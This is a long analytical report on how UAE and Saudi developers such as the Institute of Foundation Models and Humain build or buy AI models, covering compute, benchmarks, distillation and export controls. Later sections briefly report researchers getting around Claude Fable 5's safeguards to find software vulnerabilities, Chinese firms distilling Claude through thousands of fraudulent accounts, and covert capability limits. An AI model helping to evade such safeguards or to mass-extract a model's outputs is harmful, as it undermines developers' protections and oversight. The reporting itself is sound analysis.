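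The Institute trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia H200 chips, eight to a server, in a cluster that also ran other work. It used the same type of server for K2-V2. The number of chips isn't clear, but it need not have been large. At 35% utilisation, 1,000 H200s could complete the flagship's pre-training in about ten weeks.

The cluster's location is also unclear. The US government authorised G42 to buy 35,000 advanced chips in November 2025, only weeks before the Institute released K2-V2, so those chips could not have been used to train it. The Institute may have used machines in another country, an older cluster in the UAE, or a UAE data centre run by an American company.

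Some of the supporting systems are American. The Institute copied saved versions of K2 Horizon to Amazon's cloud and ran the reinforcement learning environments there. It publishes its training logs on a site run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company.

Cerebras, by contrast, ran K2 Think for users. Its very large chips produced about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed, so a 32,000-token answer took 16 seconds instead of nearly three minutes. Cerebras also offers K2 Horizon to customers, as do Amazon, the Dutch cloud company Nebius and G42's Compass platform. G42 helped launch K2 Think, but only people from the Institute wrote the technical paper. There is no clear evidence that G42 supplied the chips used to train any of the K2 models.

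### How sovereign is K2?

In January 2026 MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2 as "100% sovereign and open from pre-training through post-training", trained only on data that the Institute had selected and prepared (*K2 Think V2*). A French company's model had generated many of the questions and answers for pre-training, and an OpenAI model had generated most of those for fine-tuning. Some of the science problems for reinforcement learning came from an Nvidia dataset.

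Sovereignty in AI usually means a country can keep using and developing a system without another country's permission. By that standard, some of the foreign inputs matter much more than others.

| Ingredient | Origin | Could outsiders cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished K2 models | The Institute | No, it has copies and can run them on any suitable chips |
| Teacher models | OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek | Not the copies it already has, but future models may stay closed |
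| Training chips | Nvidia | Yes, if it rents them or needs new ones |
| Cloud services around training | Amazon and others | Yes, though it could replace them |
| Researchers abroad | Silicon Valley and Paris | Partly, because American and French law applies to their work |

The claim is fair for K2 Think V2 as a finished product. Unlike the first K2 Think, it doesn't depend on Alibaba's base model, and the Institute knows how to make another model of the same kind. The claim is less fair for the next model, because the Institute will need more chips to keep up, as well as stronger teacher models unless it can replace them with its own methods. Using Chinese teacher models could also become a political problem for the UAE, whose access to American chips depends on keeping its distance from China.

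For K2 Horizon, MBZUAI emphasized openness more and described the UAE's models as "developed by national institutions". That description is easier to defend, since an institution can be Emirati even if some of its staff and equipment are abroad.

### Falcon: from one very large model to small ones

TII had tried large-scale training before the Institute existed. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Its later models were much smaller. Falcon 2, in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, the largest Falcon 3 model, in December 2024, had 10 billion, and Falcon-H1, in 2025, had up to 34 billion.

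When Falcon 2 came out, Hakim Hacid, then acting chief researcher of TII's AI unit, explained the change by saying that developers were recognising the benefits of smaller models. He said these models need less computing power, help to meet sustainability goals and can run on local devices instead of in a data centre. With Falcon 3, TII also stressed that people could run the models on a laptop.

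At two bytes per parameter, Falcon 180B takes up 360 gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips, while the largest Falcon-H1 takes up 68 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Falcon-H1 also saves memory on long texts because it combines attention, which stores information about every earlier token, with a second mechanism that keeps a fixed-size summary.

The largest Falcon-H1 is smaller than Falcon 180B, but TII trained it on 18 trillion tokens rather than 3.5 trillion, so the two runs took almost the same amount of compute. Training a small model for longer takes more compute at the start but less each time the model is used, and many other developers have made the same choice.

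TII's stated reasons are convincing for a public research centre that wants people to use its models. It may also have been responding to its experience with Falcon 180B, which was expensive to run and was soon matched by much smaller models. To reach the frontier, TII would have to start making much larger training runs again, and its recent releases give no sign that it plans to.

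## Humain and the Saudi plan to supply AI models

Humain wants to supply AI models to the whole Arabic-speaking world, but MiniMax, a Chinese company in Shanghai, built its strongest one. Humain commissioned the model, humain-m3, which has 428 billion parameters, and presented it on 3 September 2026. In Humain's published results, it beat two of the best American models on Arabic tests. Humain has also made agreements with French, Canadian and American developers. These deals have brought it better models and more customers, but there is little evidence so far that its own engineers are learning to train models as large as humain-m3.

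### Supplying models and renting out chips

Humain described itself as "delivering full-stack artificial intelligence capabilities globally" in its announcement of humain-m3, which GDN Online carried. "Full-stack" means it wants to work at every level, from data centres to apps. When Humain launched its chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he wanted "to serve the Kingdom, the Arabic-speaking world, and beyond".

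Humain's plans for data centres are much more specific than its plans for models. The data centre plans include capacities in megawatts, contractors and named tenants. The main figure in the model plans is the size of the audience, more than 400 million Arabic speakers.

Humain needs land, electricity, chips and customers to rent out computing power, and it earns the same rent whatever the customers train. To supply models, it needs models that people want to use, but it doesn't have to train them itself. Humain Node, its platform for developers and companies, offers other companies' models as well as its own. Middle East AI News described the strategy as an open marketplace that is not tied to any one model. Humain could therefore become an important supplier of AI in the region while training very little.

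Humain also sells products built on models. According to Arab News, these include Humain Chat, a line of computers called Horizon and a business product called Humain One.

Renting out chips can also hinder training. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reported that Humain agreed in July 2026 to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian developer. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that is about 16,000 chips, nearly half the number the US government authorised for Humain in 2025. At the retail price of $5.00 an hour for an Nvidia GB300, those chips would bring in about $700 million a year. A large customer on a long contract would pay less, but Humain would still give up substantial income if it kept that many chips for its own researchers.

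### ALLaM, from the state data authority to Humain

The National Center for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), developed ALLaM, Humain's main family of models, before Humain existed.

The centre trained one early version, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch. It first used 4 trillion tokens of English text, then 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English, according to Humain's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*. There is far more good text in English than in Arabic, so the model could learn general knowledge and reasoning from English first. The centre kept some English in the second stage because a model that trains only on new material tends to lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. By the usual rule, the two stages took:

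6 × 7 billion × 5.2 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The next important version, ALLaM 34B, came out with Humain Chat in August 2025. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025) called developing it Humain's "first major challenge". According to the abstract of *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, however, SDAIA introduced the ALLaM family and Humain later adopted the 34B model for its chatbot. The second account fits the dates better. Humain was only three months old when the model came out, so much of the work must have started at SDAIA. Humain also acknowledged that ALLaM 34B built on SDAIA's earlier models.

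The training data included more than 500 billion Arabic tokens. Good Arabic text is scarce and scattered, so Humain built its own system for collecting and checking it. More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped check and improve the data, according to Arab News. Those figures don't show how many Humain engineers can run a large training job.

Yaser Al-Onaizan, who led ALLaM's development, said the model's advantage was its grasp of dialects, religion and history. Humain intended it for consumers, who could switch between Arabic and English in the free chatbot and dictate in several dialects, and for banks and government bodies, which could run it in the kingdom under Saudi data protection law.

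Arab News reported that independent evaluations had ranked ALLaM 34B as the most advanced "Arabic-first" system, a category that excludes Claude and GPT. The UI-level evaluation also found strong results, including in dialects and in mixing languages, but it tested the model through Humain Chat because the service was closed. Filters or other software in the chatbot could have affected the answers, so the results apply to the whole product.

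In October 2025 Arab News praised ALLaM as a sign that Saudi Arabia was creating its own technology "instead of adapting foreign technologies". Less than a year later, Humain presented a larger model adapted from foreign technology.

### How humain-m3 was made

The starting point was MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model that MiniMax launched on 1 June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax-M3*. It accepts text, images and video, with inputs of up to a million tokens. MiniMax designed it for programming and for agents that use software tools.

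MiniMax then continued pre-training on more than 1 trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic, at least twice as much Arabic as Humain reported for ALLaM 34B. For 1 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is less computation than the Saudi centre used for its 7-billion-parameter model. The new model has about 60 times as many parameters in total, but MiniMax had already done most of the training. The estimate excludes the base model's training and any later post-training.

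MiniMax appears to have trained the model. The headline of the original release from Humain (2026) called it "Developed by MiniMax", and the text said that Humain had commissioned it and MiniMax had delivered it. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial press, instead described a local team adding data and training resources to a Chinese base model. Humain may well have supplied Arabic data, since it had spent a year collecting it for ALLaM. But its release is the better evidence of who did the training, and Humain had good reason to claim more credit if it could.

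Neither Humain nor MiniMax appears to have disclosed where the training took place, who owned the chips or what Humain paid. Many data centres in China, Saudi Arabia or elsewhere could have handled the job, because 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips at 35% utilisation could have finished the Arabic pre-training in under five days. Humain's 35,000 authorised GB300s could in theory have done it in 75 minutes. Humain therefore more likely hired MiniMax because it lacked time, experience or a strong base model than because it lacked chips.

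### The seven Arabic benchmarks

Humain published average scores across seven public Arabic benchmarks, weighted equally. Wallstreetcn reported the figures for the main rivals and the gain over the base model, from which the base model's score can be calculated.

| Model | Average score | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 89.37% | 10.63% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 87.34% | 12.66% |
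| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.30% | 12.70% |
| MiniMax-M3, the base model | 80.34% | 19.66% |

The Arabic training seems to have worked. It raised the average score by 9.03 percentage points and removed almost half of the base model's errors. Humain-m3 leads the American models by about two points and came first on five of the seven tests.

Humain compared its model with strong rivals, including Claude Opus 5, which led the Intelligence Index in August 2026. This was a tougher comparison than the one the Institute of Foundation Models chose for K2 Horizon. Chance probably doesn't explain the result. If each test had 1,000 questions, luck would typically change the difference between two averages by only about half a point.

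The choice of tests is a bigger problem. Humain or MiniMax presumably picked the seven, and a different selection could remove a two-point lead. The tests are public, so a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily contain some of the questions and answers. Humain's announcement did not describe any check for this. An outside laboratory could test the model on private questions, but so far the published scores come from the companies that made and paid for it.

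Small mistakes in a test's set-up can also alter the ranking when the top three models are within about two points of each other. The first version of the Arabic leaderboard run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had a bug that left out passages that some questions referred to in two benchmarks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. Correcting it changed some scores slightly, according to a note added in June 2026 to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025).

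Even if its test lead is reliable, humain-m3 would not be a frontier model. The announcement contained no new results for programming, science or long tasks on a computer, and further training on Arabic could have weakened the base model in those areas or left it about as good as before. The seven tests cover language understanding and reasoning, but an agent working in Arabic also has to search local websites, judge which sources to trust and complete a job. Wallstreetcn cited K-BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires this kind of work in Korean. Leading global models scored only between 30% and 45.67% on the part that people had checked. A comparable Arabic test would be a much better measure of whether humain-m3 can do useful work for a Saudi ministry.

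Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) opened with the popular but incorrect claim that the model was the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic. ALLaM and Jais were both years older.

### Safety training and the promised weights

Humain presented humain-m3 as a preview for research and evaluation, and let developers use it through Humain Node before safety training was complete. It aimed to publish the weights under MiniMax's community licence in October 2026, after that training.

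On 7 September *HUMAIN M3*, an entry in LLM Reference's catalogue of language models, listed the weights as not released. Neither Humain nor MiniMax appears to have announced by early December that the weights were out or that the safety training was finished. Humain may have found problems and be taking time to fix them, which would be a good sign, or the project may have lost priority. Humain has not published a safety framework, so outsiders don't know which tests the model must pass before release.

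On 23 October MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, which also has 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). The release does not fulfil Humain's promise, because M3.1 Flash is MiniMax's own model, and it leaves Humain with an Arabic version of an older base. To benefit from MiniMax's improvements, Humain would need someone to repeat the Arabic training, the testing and the safety work on the new model.

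### American objections to the Chinese link

Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) observed that Saudi Arabia is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. This is awkward for Humain because its data centres depend on American export licences.

American officials have objected to Chinese links in the Gulf mostly over equipment, as with G42, and access to chips. Downloading a Chinese model's weights is different because it doesn't give a Chinese company American chips. Humain can also run the model on its own servers without MiniMax seeing what users type.

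Where the training took place matters more. If MiniMax's engineers trained humain-m3 on Nvidia chips in a Saudi data centre, a Chinese company was using those chips, which the American rule of November 2026 now restricts. A few days on 1,000 chips might not count as significant computing power under that rule, but training a new Arabic version of every MiniMax model in Saudi Arabia might. Humain would then be risking its chip supply for a model it could have obtained another way.

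In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on a huge scale and train their own models on them. If M3 was trained on those answers, some of humain-m3's ability comes from Claude, the model family it beat on the Arabic tests.

*Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Chen saw the deal as part of a shift from selling finished models to exporting technical standards. American officials who want other countries to use American models as well as American chips could cite Chen's view to support their case.

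But American pressure can also push customers towards China. Wallstreetcn pointed to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Within days, an American export control order forced the company to suspend access, and worldwide service resumed in July, less than three weeks later. A government that had built tax or hospital systems on Fable 5 would have had good reason to want a model that nobody could switch off from abroad.

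### Agreements with other developers

Humain's other agreements do not give it a frontier model. Several describe what the companies plan or hope to do, and press coverage does not always distinguish these plans and hopes from firm commitments.

| Partner | Date | Agreed | Planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (United States) | November 2025 and February 2026 | Humain invested $3 billion | Data centre of about 500 megawatts |
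| Cohere (Canada) | July 2026 | At least 50 megawatts of computing power for Cohere's next models | Joint work on models for Saudi use |
| Mistral (France) | August 2026 | Collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros | Frontier models that are strong in Arabic; use of Humain's data centres |
| Reflection AI (United States) | September 2026 | Humain hosts Reflection's open-weight models | Purchase of computing power; custom versions of the models |

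Humain could learn most from its agreement with Mistral. According to Mistral (2026), the two companies will develop and adapt advanced models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice. They also plan to develop frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic. The announcement did not specify a size, a date, who would own the weights or how many Humain engineers would take part, and it included a warning that later commercial agreements could change the outcome.

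Mistral has trained large models from scratch for years, which Humain has not. But Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American and Chinese ones, so it would also have to catch up to build a frontier model with Humain. The statement also doesn't specify how the hundreds of millions of euros are divided between research, computing power and sales. If most of the money pays for Mistral's products, the deal is mainly a purchase.

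Humain will run open-weight models from Reflection AI, an American start-up, in Saudi Arabia, and the two companies are exploring custom versions and a purchase of computing power (The Datatech Times, *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment*, 2026). Hosting the models locally gives Saudi customers an American alternative to humain-m3 and keeps their data in the country. Humain will also learn how to run large models for many users, which is a valuable skill but a different one from training them.

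The xAI deal involved the most money, with Humain investing $3 billion. That was more than the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco promised Humain for 2026. SpaceX took over xAI in the same period, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. Humain may make a good profit on the shares, and the investment may help it win xAI as a data-centre customer. But a small shareholder does not normally get a company's model weights or training methods, and there is no public indication that Humain did.

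### Funding and the planned share listing

Humain has a rich owner but can't rely on unlimited state money. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that in September 2026 Humain was preparing a share listing and seeking billions of dollars from outside investors while the kingdom reined in public spending. Hancock warned that Humain could find it difficult to attract customers and build projects in the right order. The Aramco deal and the infrastructure loans followed in November.

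In October 2025 Amin set a goal of listing Humain in Saudi Arabia and on a foreign exchange within three to four years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. On 5 September 2026 he advertised on LinkedIn for a small team to prepare the listing (Martin, 2026, *HUMAIN prepares to go public*). According to Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper, candidates needed experience at large consulting firms and with earlier listings, and their work would include testing Humain's strategy and turning it into a convincing story for investors. Amin did not update the timetable.

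The listing could affect how seriously Humain pursues its own models. Investors will probably prefer the predictable income from a data centre with a ten-year tenant to a large training run, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce a model that a free Chinese one overtakes within months. But a company that only rents out buildings and chips is worth less than one with its own successful AI products, so Humain also has a financial reason to keep offering a model under its own name.

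### Is Humain buying skill or only models?

One argument for buying a model is speed. Humain launched humain-m3 only three months after the launch of MiniMax-M3, and went from a model with 34 billion parameters to one with 428 billion. Training a comparable base model from scratch would have taken much longer and could have failed. A finished model also brings in users, and Humain can learn from their requests what Arabic speakers need. Many governments have reached the same conclusion. Wallstreetcn cited figures from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, on 184 state-backed AI projects in 67 countries. The number that trained their own versions of open-weight models had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

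Abu Dhabi's experience offers some support for this approach. The Institute of Foundation Models built K2 Think on an Alibaba model and followed it three months later with a model of its own. But the Institute had already trained models, and its own researchers did the work on Alibaba's model and learned from their mistakes. MiniMax's engineers probably got most of that practice with humain-m3.

Humain is also likely to need MiniMax again. It could switch to another base model, but would have to repeat the training and testing and change how it runs the model. Wallstreetcn saw this difficulty as an attraction of such deals for Chinese companies, because it keeps customers from leaving and creates demand for long-term technical support.

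Humain depends less on MiniMax than it would if it rented access to a closed model. If MiniMax stopped cooperating, Humain could presumably keep running humain-m3, and it could try to improve the model on its own. An organisation that holds a model's weights can gradually become independent of its supplier if it has capable engineers, but without them its model will slowly go out of date.

On the present evidence, Humain bought a model from MiniMax and may also have paid for a chance to learn from Mistral. It is still developing ALLaM and still has the people who worked on it. If Humain's own staff trained a large new ALLaM model and described it in a technical report as detailed as those from Abu Dhabi, that would be good evidence that its staff are learning. Humain does not appear to have released such a model since the 34B version of August 2025.

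## Which shortcuts could bring a compute-rich developer close to the frontier

A Gulf developer with 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and few experienced researchers could probably get within about three months of the best closed models. It would have to start from the best open-weight model, train it on the answers of other strong models, and use most of its chips for reinforcement learning. To go further, it would need people who have built a frontier model before. Buying shares in a frontier company would not help, because shareholders don't get the weights or the methods.

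The chip costs in the table assume the $2.31 to $5.00 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for a GB300.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Likely cost | How close it can end | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying published recipes | Papers, open data and a full training run | A model of one's own | $4–8 million in chip time for a run the size of K2-V2's | Six to eight months behind, like K2 Horizon | Chip suppliers and the US government |
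| Continued training of an open-weight model | Someone else's weights and new text | An adapted copy | Under $1 million in chip time for a medium-sized job | About as far behind as the base model | Nobody, once the weights are downloaded |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | Some of that model's skills | Millions of dollars | Usually somewhat behind the teacher | The teacher's owner and its government |
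| Reinforcement learning | A good base model, gradable tasks and many chips | Better reasoning and agent skills | $150–830 million at the scale of the late-2025 leaders | Level in skills that a program can grade | Chip suppliers and the US government |
| Hiring or buying a team | Very high pay, and chips to work with | Know-how | Up to billions of dollars | The frontier itself | The researchers, and governments that review takeovers |
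| Owning shares | Investment capital | Profits and perhaps some influence | Billions of dollars | No model | The company and its government |

### Copying recipes and adapting open weights

Published methods are enough to build a good model, but no Gulf developer has reached the frontier with them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), which tracks state-backed AI projects around the world, found that every national model built from scratch is far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. A Gulf state could pay for a larger training run, but the leading companies keep most of their current methods secret.

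A developer that downloads the best open-weight model starts much closer to the frontier. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, roughly half K2 Horizon's gap at release. Continued pre-training on 1 trillion tokens, about as many as humain-m3 received, would cost only $100,000 to $220,000 in GB300 time.

Training a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would not strain a Gulf cluster. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores several numbers for each one. That comes to about 45 terabytes, the memory of some 160 GB300s. A developer would use more chips than that to finish sooner, but still only a small part of 35,000.

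Continued pre-training alone leaves the model's general abilities near those of the base, but a developer can add much more training of its own. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its March 2026 model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model. Composer 2 competed with leading closed models at programming, the only field Cursor had trained it for.

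The main risk is that Moonshot could keep its next model closed and leave the developer with an ageing base.

### What distillation adds

Cheng and colleagues found that training on another model's worked solutions brought K2 Think to about 79% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before any reinforcement learning. K2 Horizon gained 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in the training stage that relied mostly on examples from Chinese models.

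In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

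At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a top model's output at the time, and with an assumed 5,000 tokens per answer, those exchanges would have cost:

16 million × 5,000 × $25 / 1 million = $2 million

Using 35,000 GB300s for 90 days would cost about a hundred times as much.

Anthropic did not say how much the three companies' models improved, and it has a commercial interest in stopping them. A delay at the Chinese developer Z.AI after access became harder is better evidence. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing American models' answers slowed Z.AI even though it already had experienced researchers and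 a strong model of its own.

According to the same article, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. Its success therefore depended partly on chips in other countries, which weakens the argument that Chinese developers prove chips are unimportant.

Training a model to imitate another can also damage its other skills. A Berkeley team unrelated to K2 Think (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from an Alibaba model. The one from Google's Gemma family got worse at everything the team tested outside mathematics and programming, while the one from the same Alibaba family as the teacher lost less. A developer that mixes answers from several unrelated teachers therefore has to check whether its own model has lost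 skills.

G42 and Humain could hardly copy MiniMax's methods, because they depend on the American government for chips and Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. They can ask a closed-model company for permission, or learn from open-weight models, as the Institute of Foundation Models did. Learning from open-weight models is cheaper and needs no approval, but it makes Gulf developers depend on Chinese progress. If Anthropic and OpenAI slow their Chinese rivals down, the models that Gulf developers learn from will improve more slowly too.

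### How far reinforcement learning gains grow with compute

Reinforcement learning is the route on which a large stock of chips helps most, but the gains level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring them and found an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

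C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain, a hundred times brings 99%, and a thousand times would add almost nothing more.

The ceiling depends on the method and the size of the model. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% of the problems by making the last step of the model's calculations more precise. Extra chips could not have made up for missing that fix. Some methods that looked better in small runs turned out worse in large ones, and an inexperienced team could spend a lot of money finding that out.

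Good training methods give predictable results, which is encouraging for a newcomer. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run to forecast the second half, and the forecast was close. They also published their recipe. Their whole study would take about half a day on 35,000 GB300s.

But the gains do not spread evenly to other subjects. The Berkeley team used reinforcement learning to train two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one got better while the other got worse. After training, the Alibaba model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers did use an approach absent from the base model's samples, but most of the improvement seems to come from choosing good strategies more often, so a weak base model limits what reinforcement learning can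 achieve.

The leading companies have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much as its predecessor, o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. If the leading models of late 2025 each took 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, as the forum estimate suggests, 35,000 GB300s would need between two and a half and six and a half months to match that, even if they ran reinforcement learning as fast as pre-training.

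A Gulf developer could afford this. Finding enough good tasks would be harder, because a model training on 35,000 chips can work through a set of mathematics problems quickly and then have little left to learn from it. A state-backed company has one advantage, which is that its country's government, oil company and banks have huge amounts of real work that it could turn into practice tasks if it can find a reliable way to grade the results.

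### How xAI caught up and Meta fell behind

xAI is the best precedent for a newcomer that relied on computing power. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 with a founding team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and other leading laboratories. In September 2024 it started up Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, which it had built in 122 days, and it soon doubled the number of chips. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 19 months after the company's launch, and was close to the best models of the time. In July 2025 Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index.

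In 2025, G42 and Humain were each authorised to buy chips equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, nearly matching xAI's first Colossus cluster. But Colossus had about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2024, while the authorised chips equal only 5% of what OpenAI had a year later. To repeat xAI's success, a Gulf developer would need several times as many chips as it was authorised to buy, and researchers as experienced as xAI's founders.

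Meta fell behind despite having plenty of chips and money. It planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers when they came out in April 2025. Meta then paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. It also made enormous pay offers to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google and others.

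The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By August, a later version had almost caught the leader on the Intelligence Index, though Meta was well behind again on the index's harder version 5. Hiring brought Meta much of the way back to the frontier in little more than a year.

The xAI and Meta cases suggest that chips are not enough without good decisions about training, and that a developer with money can hire people who make better decisions. Neither case isolates the effect of talent, though, because both companies had far more computing power than any Gulf developer.

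A Gulf company can match Meta's pay but may not be able to offer the same colleagues. It can open a laboratory in California, as the Institute of Foundation Models has done. Buying an entire American company would be harder because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks, can recommend that the president block it.

### Why MGX's shares don't bring weights or methods

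The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX owns shares in several of the companies that Gulf developers would have to catch up with. It invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

A company's weights and training code belong to the company, not to its shareholders. Shareholders can receive dividends, sell their shares and vote on certain decisions, and large private investors often negotiate for financial reports. None of these rights entitles an investor to a copy of the weights or code, and directors who handed over a copy of the company's main product would harm the other shareholders.

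MGX's share of Anthropic is also likely to be small. The February round valued the company at $380 billion, so an investment of $1 billion would have bought about a quarter of one percent.

An investor can get access to a model through a separate contract. Microsoft, for example, can use OpenAI's models in its own products because it negotiated a licence along with its investment. MGX has announced no such licence. If MGX sought one, the American government would probably look into it. CFIUS can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or secret technical information.

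OpenAI may well run its best models at Stargate UAE, which would put the model weights in the country, but G42, as the landlord, has no right to copy the weights.

Shares can still make a developer a preferred customer, and gains from a rising share price can pay for chips and salaries. The shares are also a hedge, because Abu Dhabi will profit from Anthropic's success even if Gulf developers fail to catch up with it.

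### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government sent it an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement that day, which Willison (2026) quoted.

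According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

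A Gulf developer that used Fable 5 to write code would have lost access for 19 days and could have used an older model in the meantime. The precedent matters more than the delay. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. The order took effect immediately, with no exception for allies, and the UAE did not get its better status under the chip rules until July.

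Suppliers also restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change to its service that makes records of Claude's reasoning harder to use for training another model. Anthropic applied it mainly to new accounts at first, then to every account using Fable 5.2. By mid-October, the American government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), so the companies were doing most of the blocking themselves.

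### Does AI research by AI make scarce talent matter less?

If AI can do much of a researcher's work, a developer with many chips and few researchers should benefit more than most. The leading companies already have large expert teams, while a Gulf developer could use AI agents for work it lacks the staff to do, such as finding out why a training run keeps failing.

There is now good evidence that AI speeds up this research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging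 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it may not apply to messier work.

But this evidence comes from a company that had the best models before its customers did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The published assessment omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers move faster. A Gulf developer can buy a similar model, but it has to work out for itself how to get the same speed-up.

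The developer may not get the model's full help either. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models. The system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), listed pre-training pipelines, software for training across many chips, and chip design as examples of the affected work. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh that tried to train a frontier model would be one of those organisations.

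Anthropic originally applied the limits without telling users. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but it kept them in place (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so. Anthropic justified the limits by saying that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

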